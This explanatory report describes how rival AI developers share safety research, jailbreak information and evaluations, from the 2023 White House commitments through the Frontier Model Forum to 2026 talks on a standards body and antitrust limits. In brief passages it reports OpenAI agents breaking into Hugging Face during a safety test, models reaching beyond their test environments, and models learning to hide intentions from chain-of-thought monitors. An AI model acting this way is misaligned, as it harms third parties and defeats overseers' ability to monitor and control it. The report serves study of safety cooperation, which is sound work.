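# How AI developers share safety research and pre-release safety reviews with competitors

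## What rival AI developers share about safety, and how it began

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI models share information with each other about how those models fail, how people attack them and what harm they could do. In one early case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published several jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information, then helped notify researchers at the other firms. It also helped notify them about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, which describe how malicious users exploit OpenAI's products. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives no dates for either case, so it is unclear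 whether competitors heard before the public did. Once notified, competitors could check their own models for the same weaknesses.

All six companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. They run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. For example, an evaluation might measure how far a new model gets in carrying out a cyberattack, or how often it misleads users. Developers use much of this testing to look for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as the ability to give substantial help with biological weapons. If a developer finds one, it can add safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users do with it, or restricting who gets access.

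Pre-deployment review is the testing, analysis and judgement a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Much of that work stays inside the company. Outsiders usually see only the system card, which the developer publishes with the model to report its test results and safeguards.

Pre-competitive research is work whose results competitors agree to share, in this case safety work that is useful to the whole industry and doesn't win any developer customers. It might include a better way of detecting jailbreaks, but not a cheaper way of training models. Capability disclosure is more delicate, because it means telling someone outside the developer that a model has a given ability, at a chosen time and level of detail. A developer could privately warn a government that a model can find flaws in banking software, or publish a paper with working examples. Both are capability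 disclosures, but they have very different consequences.

### Where the information goes

AI developers give safety information to competitors, governments, third-party evaluators and the public. People tend to call all of this "sharing", which makes it hard to tell what a company has promised.

The confidential exchange among members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is the clearest case of sharing with competitors. About a year after the members signed an agreement on the exchange, the FMF's *Progress Update* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things they had shared. The FMF says the exchange has helped firms improve the security of their models, but it does not say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed because of one, so outsiders cannot verify the benefit.

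Governments have had less consistent access. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Such access is voluntary, but incident reporting to governments usually isn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes incident reporting as a one-way notice that is triggered by a defined event and generally required by a law or order. Sharing among developers, by contrast, is continuous and mutual, and it works only while the participants trust each other.

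Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised them permanent employee-level access in September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that OpenAI would do so too, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. An evaluator with this access can see far more of a model than a competitor would, and can check claims that readers of the system card have to accept.

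The public learns about safety from system cards, research papers and announcements of things that went wrong. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that by the end of September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that some of its models had reached beyond their test environments. Competitors also learn from what a developer publishes, without any agreement between them. Attackers learn from it too, so a developer may tell its rivals about a jailbreak in confidence and tell the public later or in less detail.

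### Why competitors share, and why they hold back

Frontier developers build their models with similar methods and overlapping data, so a flaw that one firm finds often also exists in its competitors' models. The disclosures about test environments fit this pattern, though three similar failures do not prove a common cause. A firm that hears of such a failure elsewhere still has good reason to inspect its own test set-up.

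An accident at one AI developer can also hurt the others, because customers, legislators and voters do not necessarily distinguish between them. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and code. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, counts the break-in among the events that made joint safety standards more urgent for Google and Anthropic as well as for OpenAI. Airlines have a similar reason to help each other on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, has pointed to them as a precedent, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

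The same information can also help a competitor catch up. If a developer warns its rivals that its next model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, they learn what to defend against, but also that this level of ability is within reach and roughly when the product will arrive. If the warning describes the tests in detail, they also learn something about how to measure their own progress towards that ability. A competitor can learn where a product is weak even from a plain jailbreak report. The Frontier Model Forum says that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear a competitive disadvantage, a regulatory penalty or legal liability. The competitive risk varies a great deal with the kind of information. A warning about a new attack reveals little about how a firm trains its models, while a full account of a safety method may reveal a lot.

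### From the White House commitments to the talks of 2026

The first formal promise to share safety information dates from 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The second of the eight commitments, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

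The detailed wording is weaker than that heading suggests. The companies promised to establish or join a forum where they would develop and adopt shared standards and best practices. The forum "can facilitate" the sharing of information about new capabilities and threats, so the sharing itself was optional. Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. While the companies promised some openness about risks, they also promised, in the next commitment, to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) as core intellectual property.

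Soon afterwards, on 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Its aims, as summarised by Anthropic (2023), included safety research, best practices and sharing knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society. The founders also tasked it with setting up secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* noted that three of the seven White House signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were not members, but suggested that they might still share information case by case. Amazon and Meta have since joined.

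In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul. The sixteen signatories were a much wider group than the FMF's members and included the Chinese developer Zhipu, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and Samsung Electronics. Their promise on sharing was less specific than the 2023 one. In AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, the signatories affirm that they will "work toward information sharing", without the 2023 wording about companies and governments or the 2023 list of subjects. A signatory could therefore claim to keep the promise by briefing only its own government.

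Another passage comes closer to an obligation. When signatories cannot publish detailed information, they should share it, as appropriate, with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". The text defines a home government as that of the country where the organisation is headquartered, but it does not define a trusted actor or indicate that a competitor would count as one.

The main Seoul commitment was each organisation's promise to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities trigger which safeguards, by the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had signed by 7 February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted four late signatories and twelve companies that had published such policies.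 These frameworks help competitors as well as the public, since each firm can read which capabilities trigger safeguards at the others. But they set out only what a company plans to do, so a competitor that wants the company's test results must get them some other way.

The FMF's members moved from general promises to a procedure in March 2025, when they all signed an agreement to share information with each other about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. The FMF and the firms' experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. Participation is voluntary, and the first version was for members only, though the FMF intends to try it with other frontier developers. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI went further by testing each other's models and publishing their findings.

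In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US standards body, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. The model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers and investment firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* showed that the talks had begun before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced models.

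The plan soon had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the planners hoped to launch it at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, a departure from what Hassabis had proposed. According to 李, the body would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not settled whether it would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide the work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that already evaluates models. No launch had become public by early December 2026.

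Not everyone in the industry wants such a body. Cohere's chief executive, whose company had signed the Seoul commitments, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety and asked who would write the rules. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and argued that each company should answer for its own products. Meta is still a member of the FMF, which suggests that companies willing to exchange warnings about attacks won't necessarily accept a common judge of their models.

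The US government has pushed companies towards outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in late September 2026 and agreed to meet regularly on standards, as Mascellino reported. On 3 December they committed to hiring external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), though an auditor's findings need not be shared with competitors.

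A developer that wants to share safety work with its competitors first has to decide which research to give them. It then has to keep the cooperation within antitrust law and set up a channel for sharing information about threats, flaws and incidents. The later steps are to test a competitor's models, exchange safety reviews before release, disclose dangerous capabilities and make sure every participant contributes honestly.

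## Deciding which safety research to share

When a developer finishes a piece of safety research, it can publish the result, pass it to competitors in confidence, show it only to an evaluator or a government, or keep it. Four questions help it choose:

1. How much would the result lower the risk of a serious failure at other firms?
2. How much would it speed up their work on more capable models?
3. Would it help attackers?
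4. Would it reveal what the developer plans to build or sell?

A result counts as pre-competitive if sharing it would make other firms' models noticeably safer without doing much to improve their products, help attackers or reveal the developer's plans.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists similar risks for rival states: joint work could advance AI capabilities worldwide, give a rival a relative gain, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software. The list covers only risks, so a company that uses it still has to estimate the benefit. The distinction between worldwide and relative gains is useful to companies too, because a method that every firm receives may leave their competitive ranking unchanged and still lead to dangerous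 capabilities sooner.

The answers also depend on who receives the result. Sharing it confidentially with competitors mostly settles the third question, but it doesn't help with the second and fourth, where the developer is worried about the competitors themselves.

### Six kinds of result

The table gives rough answers for six typical results. The ratings are judgements, and the details of a particular case could change any of them.

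| Result | Lowers risk at other firms | Speeds up their capabilities | Helps attackers | Reveals commercial plans | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | High | Low | Low, except in weapons-related tests | Low | Publish the method and hold back hazardous questions |
| Interpretability tool | Medium | Low, but rising | Low | Low | Publish after checking for insights that would speed up training |
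| Training method that makes models safer and more useful | High | High | Low | Medium | Decide case by case |
| Classifier against biological misuse | High | Low | High if details leak | Low | Share the design and keep the training examples private |
| List of known attacks | High | Low | High | Low to medium | Give it to competitors in confidence |
| Description of a training run | Low | High | Low | High | Keep it, apart from facts that bear on safety |

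An evaluation consists of software that runs the test and questions for the model to answer. The software is usually safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues cite two general testing platforms, the UK's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, as shared infrastructure that is unlikely to expose sensitive information. Sharing the questions can be riskier, since a good test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon contains some of the knowledge it tests for. A competitor with the exact questions can also train its model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem.

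Interpretability research examines the computations inside a model to explain why it behaves as it does. A tool that exposes hidden goals in one model may do the same in another, and for years such tools seemed to have no commercial use. However, a researcher who understands a model well enough may also see how to improve it. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* supports the field but argues that researchers should not publish insights that could significantly advance capabilities. It proposes sharing those insights freely only among people from several organisations who have promised not to use them to advance capabilities. Members who work for frontier developers would have to keep that promise even though their employers would have strong reasons to want it broken.

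The decision to share is hardest for training methods that make a model both safer and more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF to make models do what people want, which also makes them better products.

A developer can share part of a result, such as the design of a misuse classifier, which sorts requests into harmful and harmless ones. The most useful public account, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), concerns cyberattacks, though its findings probably mostly apply to biology too. It describes how Google DeepMind built probes, small classifiers that read the internal signals a large model produces while it processes a request. The model produces those signals anyway, so running a probe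 takes very little extra compute. A probe works only with the model it was built for, so competitors need the design and training advice, both of which Google DeepMind published, rather than the probe itself. An attacker would gain more from the training examples, which in biology would include a collection of dangerous requests, and from the scores at which the classifier intervenes.

Developers can exchange lists of known attacks in confidence, as the FMF's members already do. A full description of a training run is almost entirely unsuitable for sharing, because it would tell competitors how to build a similar model and roughly what product to expect. But a few facts about a run matter for safety, such as whether training penalised what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. That kind of training can teach a model to hide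 its intentions. A developer can disclose whether it trained that way without revealing its data, budget or methods.

### What sharing is worth to the sharer

Most results that easily pass the test don't need a calculation. For the rest, a rough one shows when sharing is worthwhile. The figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a developer has a finding that would cut one competitor's chance of a serious incident by one percentage point, and that such an incident would cost the developer $5 billion through lost trust and new restrictions. Sharing the finding would save the developer an expected $50 million (0.01 × $5 billion), so it pays unless the developer would lose more than that by helping its competitor.

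In general, a developer gains from sharing when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the reduction in the competitor's chance of an incident, *L* is what the incident would cost the sharer, and *C* is the sharer's competitive loss. The last of these is the hardest to estimate. A reasonable starting point is the time the competitor would need to reach the same finding alone, multiplied by what a lead of that length is worth in sales. For an evaluation method the answer may be close to zero. For a training method that makes a chatbot noticeably better, it could easily exceed $50 million.

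One percentage point is a large reduction in risk for a single finding. If the reduction is a tenth of that, the benefit falls to $5 million, and the months that senior researchers spend preparing a paper start to matter. If instead all five other FMF members each cut their risk by a full point, the benefit rises to $250 million, but the competitive loss rises too.

The $5 billion should be a net figure, because a competitor's incident could also send customers to the sharer. The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, most of the people harmed would have no connection with either company. A company that considers only its own gains and losses will therefore share less than the public would want.

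Reciprocity can make sharing worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose the expected benefit of sharing is $50 million and the competitive loss is $80 million. Suppose also that an incident at the sharer's own company would cost it $8 billion, and that the competitor has a finding that would cut the chance of one by a percentage point. That finding is worth $80 million to the sharer. If sharing first raises the chance of receiving it by 50 percentage points, the expected benefit of sharing rises by $40 million to $90 million, which exceeds the competitive loss.

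The extra $40 million exists only if the competitor's decision to share depends on what it receives. If the competitor would have published its finding anyway, or would take the sharer's work and return nothing, the benefit is still $50 million. So reciprocity is a reason to share within a group that can exclude members who only take, since a company can't withhold a published paper from anyone.

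### What firms have shared in practice

The best-known joint paper is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). Its contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), universities and independent research groups. They wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit their employers to anything.

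Every developer could lose the opportunity to make models safer by monitoring their written reasoning. Nearly all frontier models use a design called the Transformer, in which information passes through a fixed series of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an earlier one only through the text the model writes. On a hard enough task, the model therefore has to write some of its reasoning in its chain of thought, where a monitor (usually another model) can check for signs of planned misbehaviour. Models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, although they don't need to, and they could do this less over time.

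Korbak and colleagues listed several ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Training that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Training on the chain of thought itself could teach a model to write reasoning that looks innocent. New designs could let models reason without text. They asked developers to create standard measures of how well a monitor can read their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when training and releasing models. The paper easily passes the four-question test, since it describes a danger common to every firm and doesn't explain how to build a better model.

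More than a year later, Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were reporting. They looked for five things:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chain of thought and the relevant details of the model's design
- how easily a person can follow the reasoning
- whether it matches the computation the model really performed
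- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone

No company reported all five, but each had appeared in at least one company's disclosures. The findings were discouraging. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

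The audit can't show whether the joint paper caused any of this reporting, but it suggests that companies find it easier to publish bad news about monitoring than to hold back a model because of it. OpenAI's decision was compatible with the paper, which recommended that developers weigh monitorability against other considerations and proposed no minimum. Davies and Bearman note that each developer may hesitate to accept the disadvantages of readable reasoning without some assurance that its competitors will accept them too. A paper signed by individual researchers doesn't provide that assurance.

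Companies have also shared tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source version of the automated auditing agents it had used in its exchange of tests with OpenAI earlier that year. One model acts as an auditor and puts the model being tested through simulated situations. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research.

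In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri, an AI test tool, to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic reasoned that people would find the results more credible if no AI developer controlled the tool. That should matter to competitors, who have little reason to publish scores from a test that a rival can rewrite. So far, though, Anthropic has named a government institute as an outside user of Petri, but no competing developer.

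The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has released a first version of a system for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Under the system, described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of task it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI have publicly endorsed it. The system helps firms agree on which jailbreaks to fix first, and it contains no working jailbreaks. This fits Bucknall and colleagues' view that shared protocols are among the easier areas for rivals to cooperate on. The FMF is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

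Competitors have also pooled money for safety research. The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, has more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic backers such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. It funds independent researchers and has made two rounds of grants. In the second, in December 2025, it chose 11 recipients from over 100 proposals and awarded them more than $5 million in total, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is using its grant to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents, and SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Other grants support work on detecting engineered biological threats and on measuring how much AI tools help people with cybersecurity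 tasks.

The fund's terms protect its sponsors' commercial plans. *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), limited funding to research on deployed versions of models, so grantees could not ask to study a system before its release. The Meridian Institute (not Meridian Labs), which managed the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the FMF took over. The FMF plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

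For companies of this size, $10 million over several years is very little. OpenAI alone promised $7.5 million to the UK government's Alignment Project (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also back the project, which awarded £27 million in its first round. Paying for outside research is easier than sharing internal findings, because competitors learn almost nothing about a company from its grants.

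### The case that important research stays inside

Published work may be only a small part of what companies know. *On closed-door AI safety research* gathers accounts from current and former staff and concludes with confidence that leading developers keep some safety research to themselves. The paper is much less sure why, and describes parts of its argument as speculative.

Accounts of how much safety research OpenAI publishes seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Both could be right, because French-Owen was describing a large staff who work mainly on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and attacks hidden in a model's inputs. But Steven Adler, another former employee, reported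 resistance to publishing research that drew attention to existential risk.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. At Anthropic, a senior researcher said in late 2023 that company policy was to publish safety research even at a commercial cost, though not all of it was published. Another said more recently that teams weigh how useful a result would be against the effort of writing it up.

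The effort of writing up research is the most ordinary reason it goes unpublished, and according to the essay, mundane reasons like this probably account for most unpublished work. Researchers under pressure to ship a model don't stop to write a paper about a small improvement to a filter. The commercial reasons are more troubling. A firm may want to be the only one that customers consider safe, or to have a head start if regulation tightens. It may also keep quiet about a technique that works but costs too much to use, since publishing it would lead people to ask why the firm doesn't use it.

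One reader of the essay questioned whether safety research wins customers. The reader argued that a company buying AI services has little reason to pay extra for a lower risk of catastrophe, because it would bear that risk whichever supplier it chose. AI developers would therefore keep their work on everyday reliability private but have less reason to withhold work on extreme risks. The author replied that the two often overlap. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks is a nuisance for a business customer and may also be an early sign of something much worse. A fix could therefore have commercial value even if it was developed to prevent catastrophe.

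The self-driving car industry suggests how competition could discourage AI developers from sharing safety research. For an April 2025 study, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in the industry and found that they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge that belonged to their companies. The interviewees also worried that shared crash data would reveal how a company designs its machine-learning systems. The comparison is imperfect because passengers in driverless cars pay for safety quite directly.

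Security is the remaining reason for withholding research, and often a good one. Attackers can immediately use instructions for breaking a released model. Some researchers also worry that published descriptions of misbehaving AI will end up in training data and teach later models to misbehave.

Only the commercial reasons for not publishing apply fully to sharing research privately with competitors. A confidential message to other developers' safety teams is much less of a security risk than publishing, and a two-page memo takes far less work than a paper. A company that cites security or lack of time for not publishing should therefore be able to say whether it told its competitors privately.

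### Whether published methods spread

Amodei (2026) is more hopeful in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic has published them, and copy responsible practices because these attract talented staff. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the firms they turned down which practice decided their choice, and says those firms almost always become more interested in that practice after a few candidates do so. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

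In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, recorded in March 2025, Amodei gave Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the first safety framework, as an example and said that the other companies followed within a few months. Many companies did publish frameworks, but competition wasn't the only cause, because the Seoul signatories had promised to do so at a government summit. A framework is also a document, and copying it takes much less work than changing how a company trains its models.

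The use of technical methods is better evidence. Anthropic researchers published work on probes for detecting misuse, and Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one of the designs. They found that probes trained on short prompts performed poorly on very long ones, because a large amount of harmless text could hide a harmful passage. They built new versions that handle long prompts better. They also combined a probe with a full language model that checks only the cases the probe leaves uncertain. In one test, this combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

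The work informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues wrote it up as a case study for other developers. Publication clearly made a competitor's product safer in this case, and the firm that published first could learn from Google's improvements. The improved probes still don't stop attackers who keep adapting their prompts.

Anthropic's constitutional AI has spread even further. In this method, a model judges answers against a written set of principles, which replaces much of the feedback people would otherwise give. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that methods of this kind, including Anthropic's, improved its models' performance on physical safety tests and also helped when a prompt tried to make the models confuse desirable and undesirable actions.

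The Chinese developer DeepSeek used constitutional AI, a safety method that Anthropic published in 2022, for a different purpose. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company had its model vote on the quality of answers and used the votes to train it on tasks that a computer can't easily check. The report credits the method with significantly better results in subjective evaluations, which means it improved the quality of the model's answers as well as its behavior. When Amodei described DeepSeek's ability to match the leading American companies as a cause for worry at the March 2025 event, Anthropic's method had already helped improve DeepSeek's model.

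These cases support Amodei's claim that methods spread, but each of these methods also benefited the firms that adopted it. Probes cut the cost of monitoring, and constitutional AI reduced the need for human feedback. Keeping chains of thought readable, however, may require a company to give up a more efficient design, and publicity about this problem did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-6 Astra. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. The successful cases also provide no evidence about research that firms never published, so Amodei and the critics of closed-door research could both be right.

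### Why the line moves

Much of what makes a model safe also makes it worth paying for. A customer who asks for a summary of a contract wants a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent clauses and admits when it is unsure. Safety researchers want the same things. RLHF began as a way to align models with human wishes, and it made possible the chatbots whose revenue then paid for more capable models. A developer that had applied the four questions to RLHF early on might well have classed it as pure safety research.

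Amodei said at a March 2025 event that Anthropic's interpretability research had no commercial value for about the first four years and was only then starting to have some. He said Anthropic published all of it because it believed that understanding models benefits everyone. Publishing will mean giving up more of a competitive advantage if the same tools start helping engineers train models faster.

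Outside researchers also need raw chains of thought to check a developer's claims about monitoring, but competitors can use them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified third parties, who can check the claims without competitors getting the chains of thought.

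Research can also become easier to share over time. Once every major developer uses a method, a paper on how to apply it safely gives nobody an advantage, and developers can agree on common rules for its use. A developer should therefore set a date to review each decision. It should also review withheld results when competitors have caught up, and open research programmes when product teams start asking for the findings.

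## Keeping the cooperation within antitrust law

A developer may hesitate to share a safety finding with competitors, even if it concludes that sharing would help them and do the developer little harm, because arrangements between rivals attract scrutiny under competition law. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would outlaw most commercial contracts, so courts apply it only to restraints they consider unreasonable.

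*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two ways courts decide whether an agreement between competitors is unreasonable. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se (in themselves), and a court condemns them without asking why the competitors made them. Most others fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. The choice of standard often decides the case, because a company facing a per se claim cannot defend itself by showing that the agreement did some good.

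Both standards require an agreement. A company that delays its own model after a bad test result has not broken Section 1, even if it announces the delay and hopes others will follow. But the agreement doesn't have to be written, and a court can infer one from meetings and messages followed by matching behaviour. Customers who prove a violation can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials decide not to.

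Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that even exchanging price data is not illegal per se. But an exchange can still be evidence of an agreement about something else, such as when to release a product. A lawyer reviewing a proposed safety exchange therefore has to consider both the information shared and what the two companies might do after reading it.

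### Five exchanges, from safest to riskiest

The table applies these rules to five things one developer might give another. The ratings are judgements based on how courts and agencies have treated other industries.

| Exchange | What the competitor learns about the business | Likely legal treatment | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack signature | Almost nothing | Rule of reason, low risk | Each firm decides alone whom to block |
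| Evaluation method | What the firm tests for | Rule of reason, low risk | Keep the method open to outsiders and optional |
| Test results for an unreleased model | How good the next product is | Rule of reason, moderate risk | Send only the safety finding, and only to safety staff |
| Planned release date | When to expect new competition | Rule of reason, high risk | Leave it out |
| Agreement to delay releases | When rivals will stay out of the market | Possibly illegal per se | Avoid without protection from a statute |

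An attack signature is a pattern that identifies an attack, such as a phrase that recurs in jailbreak prompts or the network addresses they come from. A competitor can use it to stop the attack but for little else. Antitrust risk arises if the companies also agree on which customers to refuse, since that could amount to a boycott.

An evaluation method is almost as safe to share, as long as it doesn't become a way to keep competitors out. If five large developers persuaded cloud providers to host only models that had passed a test costing $10 million to run, a start-up could fairly argue that they were using safety to exclude it. One contributor to *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Developers can lower the risk by letting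 outsiders comment on the method and leaving each company free to use a different one.

Test results for an unreleased model are harder to share because they mix safety information with product information. A safety team might write that the model due in March is 30% better at coding than the current one, and that it gives dangerous chemistry advice when asked in Finnish. Competitors need to know only about the Finnish requests, so they can test their own models in less common languages. The team can send only that finding, and only to people who work on safeguards and have no say in product plans. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

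A competitor learns almost nothing about safety from a planned release date, but can use it to decide how hard to compete. A company that knows its rival will launch nothing before June can put off a price cut until May. If two companies exchange dates and both then release later than planned, a plaintiff will argue that they used the exchange to agree on the delay. Timing sometimes matters for safety, for instance when software makers have to fix a flaw before a model that can exploit it is released. The developer can then give the date to the software makers or to a government without telling its competitors.

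A legal analysis on Mondaq, which carries law firms' commentary, likewise treats discussing capabilities, release timing and training investment as a greater antitrust risk than discussing vulnerabilities. It advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, keep making their own decisions and consider whether the arrangement excludes anyone. In practice, a lawyer can approve the agenda before a meeting, and each company can separately record why it acted on what it heard.

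### Agreements to delay or slow development

An agreement to delay carries the most antitrust risk of any exchange in the table, but it may also be the most useful for safety. A developer that stops alone falls behind its competitors, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop.

Amodei made the best-known proposal of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that AI was improving faster than companies could make it safe, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. Amodei proposed slowing progress without halting it. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access. Frontier developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Later, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that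 some of the coordination between companies would be legally challenging and would need government support.

An agreement to release products later is legally risky because it is, on its face, an agreement to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn output limits between competitors as illegal per se. The Court made an exception in that case, which concerned limits on televised college football, and applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist without some agreement between its teams. It still found the limits unlawful. AI developers would find it harder to claim the same treatment, since each of them can build and sell a model without the others.

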